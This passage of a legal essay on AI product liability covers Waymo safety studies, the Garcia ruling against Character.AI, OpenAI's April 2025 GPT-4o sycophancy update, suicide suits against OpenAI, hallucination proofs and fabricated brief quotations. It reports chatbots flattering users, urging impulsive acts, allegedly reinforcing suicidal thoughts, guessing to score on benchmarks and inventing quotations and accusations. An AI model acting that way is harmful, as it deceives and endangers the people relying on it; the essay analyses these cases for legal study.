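| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Crashes reported to police | 55% |
| Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024 | 25.3 million | Property damage claims | 88% |
| Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024 | 25.3 million | Bodily injury claims | 92% |
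| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) |

The insurance study is useful because it doesn't depend on what Waymo or the police chose to report. It also compared Waymo with recent cars that have driver-assistance features, and the reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent. The 2025 study found the largest improvement at intersections, 96 per cent, with an interval narrow enough that the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

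The studies have limits that matter for liability. Their human benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a fleet can easily beat them without matching a driver who is always attentive. The studies also cover only part of Waymo's driving. The company had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by December 2025, three times the distance in the 2025 study, and passed 200 million in February 2026. The freeway and school-bus failures behind its recalls mostly happened after the driving these studies cover.

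Deaths are much harder to compare than injuries. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025) quotes an estimate that more than 39,000 Americans died in crashes in a year. Americans drive over three trillion miles a year, so average drivers would cause about two deaths in 170.7 million miles. Even if a fleet caused none over that distance, average drivers would have about a one-in-eight chance of doing the same. City streets differ from the national average, which adds to the uncertainty. Schneier also reprints the abstract of *Driving to Safety* (2016), which calculated that demonstrating reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. According to that paper, test fleets could never cover such distances before release, but Waymo is covering them after release, on public roads.

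### Should a good record settle the matter?

In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Mark Geistfeld proposed judging whether an automated car is reasonably safe by the performance of its fleet. Every car in the fleet runs the same software, so in effect one driver drives all of its miles, and a court should look at that driver's whole record rather than a single manoeuvre. If testing before sale shows that the fleet is safe enough, and the maker warns buyers about the remaining risk, the maker would not be liable for crashes that occur while the system works as designed. It would still be strictly liable for malfunctions, such as those caused by a programming bug.

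The proposal would let a maker know its likely liability before selling a car, and it would spare injured people and courts expensive arguments about why a neural network acted as it did at a particular moment. It also counts crashes that juries don't see because the design prevented them.

Yet the fleet's record and the reference driver can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a fleet has 90 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers, and one of its cars hits a vehicle that cut in 12 metres ahead at the speeds in the example. The reference driver needed only ten metres to avoid a crash, so this one was preventable, but under Geistfeld's standard it would count as part of an acceptable record. Now suppose a car from a dangerous fleet hits a vehicle that cut in four metres ahead. Even a careful human would have crashed, so the fleet's failings may not have contributed to the injury, and the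 injured person would still have to prove that they did.

Geistfeld's exception for bugs is also hard to apply to learned systems, because it requires deciding whether a failure was caused by a bug, which the fleet standard was supposed to make unnecessary. One could call the cause of Waymo's school-bus violations a bug, because engineers found it and fixed it, or the ordinary performance of the software as released. The maker is strictly liable for a bug, but the fleet's good record protects it from liability for ordinary performance.

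A fleet-wide average can also hide a group of people for whom the system is worse. Crashes could fall by 80 per cent overall and still rise in some uncommon situation, such as on roads with temporary signs. Breaking the record down by type of crash helps, as the 2025 study did with eleven types, but each type then has fewer crashes and a wider uncertainty interval.

### A human or a machine as the comparator

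Regulation 157's reference driver and Waymo's crash-rate studies both measure machines against people. In *The End of Accidents* (2021), Matthew Wansley argues that the law should expect more, because machines can watch in every direction at once and don't get tired, so they could prevent crashes that no human driver could. If companies are liable only for crashes that a careful person could have avoided, they have little financial reason to develop systems that do better. Wansley would therefore make them pay for a much wider range of crashes than a negligence rule would.

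In the cut-in example, a machine that began to brake 0.35 seconds after the other car left the middle of its lane would need a gap of 5.5 metres to avoid a crash, while the reference driver needs 10.0. At gaps between those distances, the machine could avoid crashes that a person could not. Under a human standard, a company whose software took a full second to react would owe nothing for any of these crashes, even if a cheap change would have halved that time.

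However, making companies pay for more crashes would raise the price of automated rides, and some passengers would drive themselves instead. If automated cars are safer than human drivers, the rule could therefore cause some crashes even though it is meant to prevent them. The number would depend on how sensitive passengers are to price and how large the extra liability is, and the crash-rate studies measure neither. Making companies pay for every crash would also bring back the "perfection tax" that Geistfeld criticises, unless safer cars lowered the bill enough to offset it.

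Miriam Buiten examines both human performance and the performance of other machines as standards of comparison in *Product Liability for Defective AI* (2024). The human standard is available from the day a product goes on sale, and people understand it, but it can miss mistakes that only machines make. A comparison with other machines would expose those mistakes, provided the other machines handle the same situations.

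Regulation 157 uses a simulated human driver to decide which crashes count as preventable, and its binding formula for cut-ins requires a faster reaction than that driver's. A court could do something similar by treating human performance as a minimum and then asking whether a feasible change to the software would have avoided the crash. This would add a minimum standard of human performance to the risk-utility test, without requiring anyone to decide in general how good a machine should be.

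Using the best rival system as the standard would be much harsher. A company would be liable for crashes that the leader's cars would have avoided, even if its own cars were far safer than human drivers. The leader's software might also depend on expensive sensors or detailed maps of a few cities, so its performance would be poor evidence of what a cheaper car could have done on an unfamiliar road.

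## Character.AI and GPT-4o: what an alternative design of a chatbot is

Under UN Regulation 157, engineers can compare a car with a simulated driver. Nobody has built a comparable model of a careful conversation partner, so people who sue over chatbots tend to argue that the company could have designed a safer chatbot. A suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, was an early test of that argument.

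He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users chat with "Characters" that imitate fictional people, celebrities and professionals. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which had employed the founders and later licensed the company's language model.

### Separating the app from its ideas

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida decided which of the plaintiff's claims could go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so her order did not decide what had happened.

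Character Technologies argued that strict liability applies only to products and that its app is a service. Florida has no definition of "product" that settles the question, so Conway turned to earlier cases. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. A mother lost her case for this reason after claiming that a video game had inspired the player who stabbed her son. But a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product when someone hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app had distracted the driver. That claim was about how the app worked, not the ideas it conveyed.

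Conway divided Garcia's complaints along the same line. Some were about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Others were about design: the app did not confirm users' ages, let them report problems or let them exclude indecent material, and it gave its Characters human mannerisms. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged design defects.

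Conway did not decide whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. Character Technologies had argued that it does, comparing the case to dismissed suits over music, films and video games, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but found that it had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human has made an expressive choice when a company leaves the choice to an AI system.

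No higher court has reviewed Conway's distinction in this case. In July 2025 she refused to certify the ruling for an early appeal, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Character.AI has since settled, Stan reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026), so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

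### Why training blurs the line

A missing age check is clearly a matter of design. Programmers write age checks, and a check works the same way whatever the Characters talk about. The human mannerisms are harder to classify. Garcia complained about the dots that appear while a Character "types" and about stuttering and noises such as "Uhm". Ordinary interface code produces the dots, but the model generates the stuttering as it does the rest of the conversation, because training made such text likely.

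Conway treated the mannerisms as part of the design. She took a similar approach to Garcia's claim that Google had supplied a defective component. The alleged defect was the language model's human-like character. Garcia alleged that Google had refused to release the founders' earlier chatbot model to the public, and that its employees had worried about people reading too much meaning into the text. Conway's order therefore allows a plaintiff to argue that a trained model's manner of speaking is a design defect.

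Her reasoning about causation could cover far more than she intended. Every sentence a chatbot writes is possible only because of how the company built the chatbot, so that reasoning alone would let someone rewrite any complaint about content as a complaint about design.

Under a narrower test, a complaint would concern design if it still made sense when the subject of the conversation changed. A model that agrees with whatever its user believes has the same fault in conversations about medicine, business and religion, so a jury can condemn that behavior without condemning any particular idea. Flattery would then count as design, and a bleak philosophical argument would count as content. The test is awkward to apply to safety filters, though. A filter that stops conversations about self-harm is as much a part of the product as brakes are part of a car, but its designers have to define it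 by subject.

A company that claims a chatbot's output as its own expression has to say that it in some sense chose that output, which is close to what a plaintiff alleging a design defect wants to prove. The company can avoid some of this difficulty by relying on users' right to listen, because that right may not depend on who is speaking.

### The GPT-4o update

The clearest public example of a design choice that changed a chatbot's manner is the update to GPT-4o that OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025. GPT-4o was then a main model in the company's chatbot, ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. AI researchers call this tendency to please "sycophancy".

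OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it happened. In the last stage of training, the model writes several replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-rated replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

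A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the score for each reply is

(1 − w) × P + w × F,

where P is the rating from the main signal, F is the rating from user feedback, and w is the weight on feedback.

| Reply | P | F | Score when w = 0.2 | Score when w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank criticism | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
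| Flattery | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Once feedback makes up a third of the score, training favours flattery over the frank reply. The model can therefore learn to flatter people without anyone deciding that it should, but someone does choose the weights in the score, and a plaintiff could point to that choice as part of the design.

OpenAI's update also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, and the company suspects that the combination caused the trouble, as with the two features behind Waymo's school-bus violations. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

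### What the tests covered

The update went through OpenAI's usual checks before release.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions about topics such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
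| Hands-on use by expert testers | How the model's replies feel in practice | Some testers thought its behaviour was slightly off |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the release process. The expert testers did not name sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

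OpenAI therefore had to choose between favorable test results and a few people's unease. It released the update because the trial users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The users' approval also could not show that the model was safe, because people tend to rate a model highly if it has learned to please them.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time.

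### Was the earlier version a reasonable alternative?

A plaintiff usually needs an expert to argue that a safer design was practical. For the April update, the alternative design is the earlier version, which OpenAI was running the day before the update and again within a week. Justice Scalia's complaint that alternative designs are limited only by an expert's imagination doesn't apply to a design that had already been in use. OpenAI would also have lost little by keeping the earlier version, apart from whatever the update improved.

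The lost usefulness is harder to measure. Users would have gone without the fresher data and the changes to memory, and the trial users seemed to prefer the new model. But if they preferred it because it flattered them, a court that counted their preference as a benefit would be counting the defect in the product's favour. The court would need to know how much they would still have preferred the new model without the flattery, and OpenAI has not published such a figure.

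There is also no published count of people harmed under each version. OpenAI described the earlier version's replies as more balanced, but that doesn't mean they were safe. The company was already worried about sycophancy in GPT-4o before the update, so the earlier version probably had a milder form of the same problem.

The comparison can help only people harmed during the few days the update was in use. Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents brought the best-known suit against OpenAI, died on 11 April 2025, about two weeks before the update's release. The version that OpenAI restored was probably close to the one he had been using. His parents would have to point to an older model or a still earlier version of GPT-4o, and show that it behaved differently in long conversations with a teenager in distress.

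### Other alternatives for a trained model

Defence lawyers see the requirement to show a feasible alternative design as a limit on these suits, along with injury and causation, according to Law360's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026). National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) also argues that the test fits the output of a language model poorly. This argument is most convincing when the plaintiff proposes a different model, but many of the alternatives in these cases are changes to the product around the model.

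| Alternative | What the plaintiff would have to show about safety | What users might lose |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier version | It gave fewer harmful replies in conversations like this one | Later improvements |
| Different rewards or training data | A model trained that way really does behave more safely | Unrelated abilities that the change happens to weaken |
| A filter or automatic cut-off | It would have caught this conversation, and stopping would have helped | Harmless conversations, and contact during a crisis |
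| A session limit | The harm built up over long use | Long projects, and company for isolated people |
| An age check | The injured person was a minor whom the check would have identified | Privacy, and access for adults whom it misjudges |
| A later model | It is safer, and the maker could have built it in time | Little, unless it costs more or does some things worse |

Training with different rewards is the most direct fix for a problem like GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, but it is also the hardest for an outsider to prove. Someone has to train and test the alternative model, which OpenAI could do far more easily than any plaintiff because it requires OpenAI's data and a great deal of computing power. If several changes caused the flattery together, removing only one might also give a misleading result.

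Filters are simpler to propose. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the Raines' allegation that OpenAI automatically blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. This is good evidence that OpenAI can interrupt a conversation, but weaker evidence that it can tell when to do so, since recognising a request for song lyrics is easier than judging whether a teenager writing about death is in danger or doing homework.

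The number of false alarms matters at ChatGPT's scale. Suppose, using invented rates, that one in a thousand of its 500 million weekly users is in serious danger, and that a filter catches 95 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 475,000 people in danger and about five million who were not. Displaying a helpline number would do the five million very little harm, but ending the conversation would do them much more, and some of the 475,000 may also be worse off for losing contact. A court therefore has to judge the filter together with the action it triggers.

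An age check would not protect most of the adults in these cases. The motion to coordinate the California suits discussed the deaths of five people, aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48 (summarised in The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Age checks also require companies to collect personal information, possibly from children, and state attorneys general are already suing OpenAI over its collection of children's data.

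### How much safer does the alternative have to be?

In civil suits, the plaintiff usually has to show that the safer design would more likely than not have prevented the injury. A design that greatly improves a chatbot's replies may still not meet this standard, because a small risk in each reply builds up over thousands of replies.

Suppose a model gives a person in distress a seriously harmful reply once in every 1,000 replies, and a different reward would reduce this to once in 5,000. The chance of at least one such reply over a conversation of n replies is

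1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the chance for each reply.

| Replies in the conversation | Chance with the original model | Chance with the safer model | Share of affected users whom the change would have spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.02% | 80% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 45% | 53% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 63% | 36% |

The change makes each reply five times less likely to be harmful. Yet a plaintiff who had received 5,000 replies would probably lose on causation, because most such users would have received a harmful reply even with the change. A plaintiff who had received 3,000 would only just win. The calculation unrealistically assumes that replies are independent and that a single harmful reply is enough to cause the injury. Real conversations may be worse, since a model's earlier replies influence its later ones. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in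 long conversations.

This arithmetic gives plaintiffs a reason to prefer alternatives that act on the whole conversation. A session limit reduces n directly, and a cut-off needs to work only once. But how well either works depends on what the user does next. Someone who reaches a limit may go to sleep, call a friend or open another chatbot, and a jury cannot learn which from any test of the model.

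### Can later fixes prove a defect?

Companies often improve a chatbot after a death or a public complaint, and plaintiffs would like to show juries the improvement. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which also limits the use of Waymo's later repairs in damages suits, generally prevents this when the improvement came after the injury. The rule covers claims of negligence, inadequate warning and design defect. It exists mainly so that people will not delay repairs for fear of losing a lawsuit.

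California's rule against evidence of later repairs is narrower. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), a man hurt in an off-road vehicle crash blamed the vehicle's aluminium gearbox. The jury heard that the manufacturer had later switched to iron, and the Supreme Court of California allowed this evidence. The state's evidence code excludes later repairs as proof of "negligence or culpable conduct", and the court reasoned that strict liability requires neither. It also thought it unrealistic to expect a mass producer to risk many more injuries and lawsuits by leaving a dangerous product unchanged, just to keep evidence of a repair from a jury.

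Under both rules, it matters whether the injury came before or after OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o. The restoration would be a later measure for somebody harmed on 26 April 2025, but it came before an injury that June, so Rule 407 would not exclude it in that case. Either person could offer the earlier version itself as an alternative design, without mentioning that OpenAI went back to it, because that version existed before the update and so is not a later measure.

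OpenAI's actions in the following months are more useful evidence for the Raines. On the day they sued, the company announced that it hoped to improve how ChatGPT blocks content and to make it easier for users to reach emergency services. Under *Ault*, the Raines could ask a California jury to treat such improvements as evidence that the earlier design was defective. The judge might have to tell jurors to ignore that evidence when deciding the negligence claim. A federal court would probably exclude the evidence unless OpenAI disputed that the improvements had been feasible.

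The argument in *Ault* is persuasive about repairs, since OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users and therefore strong reasons to withdraw the April update whatever a jury might later hear. The argument is less persuasive about candour, because nothing obliged OpenAI to publish the weaknesses in its testing or its testers' doubts. A company worried about litigation could have withdrawn the update with a short notice. Many federal courts exclude evidence of a repair but not of the investigation behind it, so a jury may hear an account like OpenAI's even under the federal rule.

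### Where Raine and the other suits stand

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that they rely partly on the consumer expectations test. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious their son's conversations had become but did not end them, according to Fortune (2025). The plaintiffs in *Benavides* made a similar argument about a car that detected a stop sign but did not brake.

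The choice of test will affect what the Raines have to prove. Most people would expect a chatbot not to encourage a child to harm himself, but what it should have said over months of conversation may need expert evidence, which in California would point to the risk-utility test. California's version is unusually favourable to plaintiffs because once they show that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. OpenAI would then have to show with evidence how much less useful a filter or session limit would make the chatbot.

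The main dispute is therefore about causation. In a filing of 25 November 2025, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports two of OpenAI's arguments: that Adam had told ChatGPT he'd had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

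A history of suicidal thoughts makes it harder to say what would have happened without ChatGPT, though the chatbot may still have contributed. The 100 referrals help OpenAI by showing that ChatGPT repeatedly gave the advice most people would want it to give. They also help the other side by showing that it repeatedly detected signs of danger, which makes a stronger response look more feasible. How much the referrals help OpenAI depends on what ChatGPT wrote between them.

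OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused the product. Its terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or evading its safeguards. That defence is weak if the misuse was foreseeable, and OpenAI tests its models on questions about suicide because it expects to receive them. But OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, so it may argue that it could not have foreseen the extent of this use when it designed GPT-4o.

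The defence based on warnings looks weaker. OpenAI tells users not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth. This is sensible advice about false statements, but it doesn't cover a risk that parents would need to know about, that a child may come to depend on the chatbot emotionally. In Florida, Conway let Garcia pursue a claim that she would have kept her son off Character.AI if she had known the danger, and did not require her to show that she usually read warnings.

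In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI under one judge in San Francisco, including the Raines' suit, over the Raines' opposition. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and worsened users' mental health. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in October 2026 lawyers filed four more private suits, which they expect to join the coordinated group, and eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own courts. Florida had sued in June. The states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. That theory depends on how ChatGPT compares with OpenAI's promises, not on an alternative design.

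Federal cases are proceeding separately. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). In another suit, over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Causation is harder to prove in suits by third parties, because a person's decision to attack someone else comes between the chatbot and the injury.

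The San Francisco cases were still in dispute on 1 December 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the suit of Charbel Habib, a father in Lebanon whose 15-year-old son, Mathias, died by suicide. Habib's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say Mathias had no history of mental health problems, so OpenAI may not be able to reuse the argument about earlier risk it made against the Raines.

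But the distinction Conway drew may be a bigger problem for the Habib case. The family alleges that ChatGPT led Mathias into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. Philosophers have defended similar ideas for centuries, and a court would not call a book of their arguments a defective product. The family's lawyers also say that the chatbot began these conversations unprompted, that its safeguards were inadequate for a 15-year-old, and that OpenAI designed it to keep people engaged. To keep the claim about design, they will probably have to base it on those choices and avoid the philosophy as far as they can.

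## Invented facts and citations: when error is mathematically unavoidable

OpenAI could make ChatGPT less flattering by restoring an earlier version, but false statements look harder to remove. Language models sometimes invent birthdays, court decisions and accusations against real people. Researchers call this hallucination, and some have proved that it must happen under certain conditions. A company sued over a false statement might cite these proofs to argue that no better design was possible. Whether that argument works depends on what each proof assumes.

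### Why a good predictor makes things up

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a huge collection of documents, then train this base model further to be helpful and accurate. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) studied calibrated base models, meaning those that give statements about as much probability as such statements have in real text.

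The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. New text always mentions some lunches that were missing from the training data, so a calibrated model has to mention unfamiliar lunches about as often as new text does. Nothing in its training data indicates which of these lunches really happened, and there are far more false possibilities than true ones, so nearly all the new lunches it describes are invented.

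To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and Vempala count the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If there are many of these, the data have probably missed many others. Their simplest result is that, with at least 99 per cent probability, the rate of invention is at least

M − C − 300 × F ÷ H − 7 ÷ √n,

where M is the share of facts that appear exactly once, C the model's miscalibration, F the number of true facts, H the number of possible false ones, and n the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny if falsehoods vastly outnumber facts and the training set is large. If half of all lunch reports appear only once, a calibrated model would invent about half of its lunches.

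Some of the proof's assumptions favour the model, namely that every training document is true and contains at most one fact. The proof also assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) separates the claim that a calibrated model must invent something from the claim about how often it does so, and notes that one version of the bound becomes uninformative once the training data are large enough compared with the statements they leave out.

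The result is little help to a company whose product invents citations. Kalai and Vempala expect references to books and articles to appear many times in the training data, so they find no statistical reason for a model to make them up. The same should be true of court decisions that later courts cite often. Kalai and Vempala suggest that invented references may have other causes, such as a model's limited capacity, and that looking references up in a database is a sensible remedy.

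### A proof that covers every program

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) proved in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that for every language model a computer can run, there is some set of correct answers the model fails to match, whatever its architecture or training.

A small version of the proof uses three models and three yes-or-no questions. Suppose model 1 answers yes to question 1, model 2 answers no to question 2, and model 3 answers yes to question 3. If we then define the correct answers as no, yes and no, every model is wrong at least once. Xu and colleagues do the same with an infinite list of models and questions, then extend the argument so that each model is wrong infinitely often.

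The proof starts with the models and constructs a set of correct answers that they fail to match. It does not show that a model must be wrong about birthdays or case law, because if a computer can calculate a particular set of answers, the program that does so gets them all right. Xu and colleagues also allow only one correct output for each question, so "I don't know" counts as an error whenever the correct output is something else.

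Errors that occur "infinitely often" can still be rare. There are infinitely many powers of ten, but they make up a vanishing share of the whole numbers. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this point in its title. The theorem also covers all software, so a court that accepted it as an excuse for a chatbot's false accusation would also have to accept it for a tax program with the wrong threshold.

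### The birthday example

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the earlier work to models that receive questions and can answer "I don't know". It connects producing false statements to an easier task, telling valid statements from invalid ones. Three of the four researchers were at OpenAI.

Imagine mixing valid answers with an equal number of random wrong ones and using the language model to sort them. An answer counts as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The share of false answers that the model produces is then at least

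2 × s − V ÷ E − δ,

where s is the share it sorts wrongly, V and E are the numbers of valid and wrong answers to each question, and δ is its miscalibration. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. A perfectly calibrated model that sorted 10 per cent of answers wrongly would therefore give a false answer at least 19.5 per cent of the time.

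If 20 per cent of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthday appears only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. They use the share of single appearances to estimate, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing, how often a new question will concern someone whose birthday the model never saw. The model can only guess those birthdays, and a guess is right one time in 365. It may still remember the birthdays it saw once, so the errors need not be on those.

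"About" covers several correction terms, which matter more when there are fewer data. These are the limits for a perfectly calibrated model, each holding with at least 99 per cent probability:

| Birthday statements in the training data | Lowest possible error rate | Error rate that a known method can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

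The right-hand column limits how much error a maker can excuse as unavoidable. If a base model trained on 100 million such statements got 35 per cent of birthdays wrong, the theorem would account for at most about 20 points of that. The other 15 would need another explanation, such as a poor model or false training data.

### Declining to answer

Kalai and colleagues nonetheless deny that products have to invent facts. Their counterexample is a program that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never invents anything. The theorem does not apply to this program because it is badly calibrated, giving dates much less often than real text does. Ordinary chatbots are not perfectly calibrated either. Before GPT-4's final training, its probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, but they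 matched less well afterwards.

The paper attributes much of the guessing that remains to grading. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right raises the expected score. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examined, nine gave no credit for declining to answer. Developers who train models to do well on such tests therefore teach them to guess when they don't know.

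Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some level t, and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a mistake. At t = 0.9 the penalty is nine points, so a model that is 80 per cent sure would lose one point on average by answering and should decline.

Declining has a cost. Suppose a legal research tool receives 1,000 questions. It is 99 per cent sure of its answer to 600 of them, 85 per cent sure on 240 and 40 per cent sure on 160, and its confidence is accurate. (These figures are invented.)

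| Rule | Correct answers | False answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 862 | 138 | 0 |
| Answer if more than 50% sure | 798 | 42 | 160 |
| Answer if more than 90% sure | 594 | 6 | 400 |

Moving from the top rule to the middle one prevents 96 false answers and loses 64 correct ones, which seems worthwhile for almost any serious use. Moving to the strictest rule prevents another 36 false answers but loses 204 more correct ones, which is worthwhile only if a false answer does at least 5.7 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

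This applies the risk-utility test to single answers, and it makes the confidence threshold a design choice that a plaintiff can challenge. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to base the penalty on real harm, because harm varies with the user and the task. This is less of a problem for a tool sold only to lawyers, since its maker knows how they will use the answers. But the calculation depends on accurate confidence estimates, and if the tool often assigns high confidence to false answers, even a strict threshold will let them through.

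### Unavoidable for which product?

A maker may argue that invented facts are unavoidable, like the risks of the rabies vaccine in comment k. The argument is sound for a model that must answer every question. If a fact is arbitrary and missing from the training data, such a model can only guess, and better engineering will not improve the guess.

The argument is much weaker as a claim about the architecture. Kalai and Vempala's bound does not depend on the transformer, the network design behind most language models, or on predicting one word at a time. It follows from how closely the model fits real text, and further training can change that fit. Some errors come from a model's design, but a better design can remove them. In ten trials in 2025, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out letter by letter and found one, which gives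 a plaintiff a clear example of an alternative design.

Error is not mathematically unavoidable in every product that contains a language model, because the maker can add a database, a checking program or a rule about when to decline. The maker can still argue that these additions would make the product less useful. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work in which models that go beyond their training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. A product that never errs may therefore have to do less, but determining how much less requires evidence about that product.

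### Tools that look things up

Many products now search for documents before they answer. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which this reduced hallucination, but they warn that a model that learned to guess may still guess when the search finds nothing useful. Searching also does not help with mistakes such as miscounting letters.

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) describes a failure of this kind in a specialised tool. Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer in a drug case, had a staff member upload court documents to CoCounsel, an AI platform from Thomson Reuters, the owner of the legal database Westlaw. He then worked on the draft for six hours and filed it. The judges became suspicious partly because the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results".

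The brief cited real authorities, but three of its quotations did not appear in them or, as far as the judges could find, anywhere else. It also said that an earlier decision had reversed a longer sentence given for a defendant's leadership role, when the court had upheld it. Howe admitted that the quotations came from the AI and that he had not checked them properly. The court removed him from the case, refused to pay him and referred him for possible discipline.

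None of the impossibility results makes these false quotations unavoidable. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for a model to contradict a document it has been given, because a program can compare the output with the document and reject a mismatch. For a quotation, the program only has to search the cited decision for the same words. The misreported outcome is harder to catch, since a checker would have to understand what the court decided.

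One brief cannot show how often CoCounsel invents quotations. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites a database of more than 280 American cases of AI misuse by October 2025, but nobody has counted the briefs lawyers wrote with AI without trouble, so we cannot calculate a rate. The Sixth Circuit also cited a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues as a warning about research tools from trusted providers. Companies update these tools often, so an error rate from an older version may not apply to the one Howe used. The most useful evidence would be a test of his version on similar briefs, with and without an automatic check of quotations.

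### Walters v. OpenAI

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in May 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia considered whether a company is at fault for releasing a model that it knows will make things up. This was a defamation case, so the court did not decide whether ChatGPT was a defective product.

In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link he had given it. After more requests, it produced a summary in which the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The real suit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl found out within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

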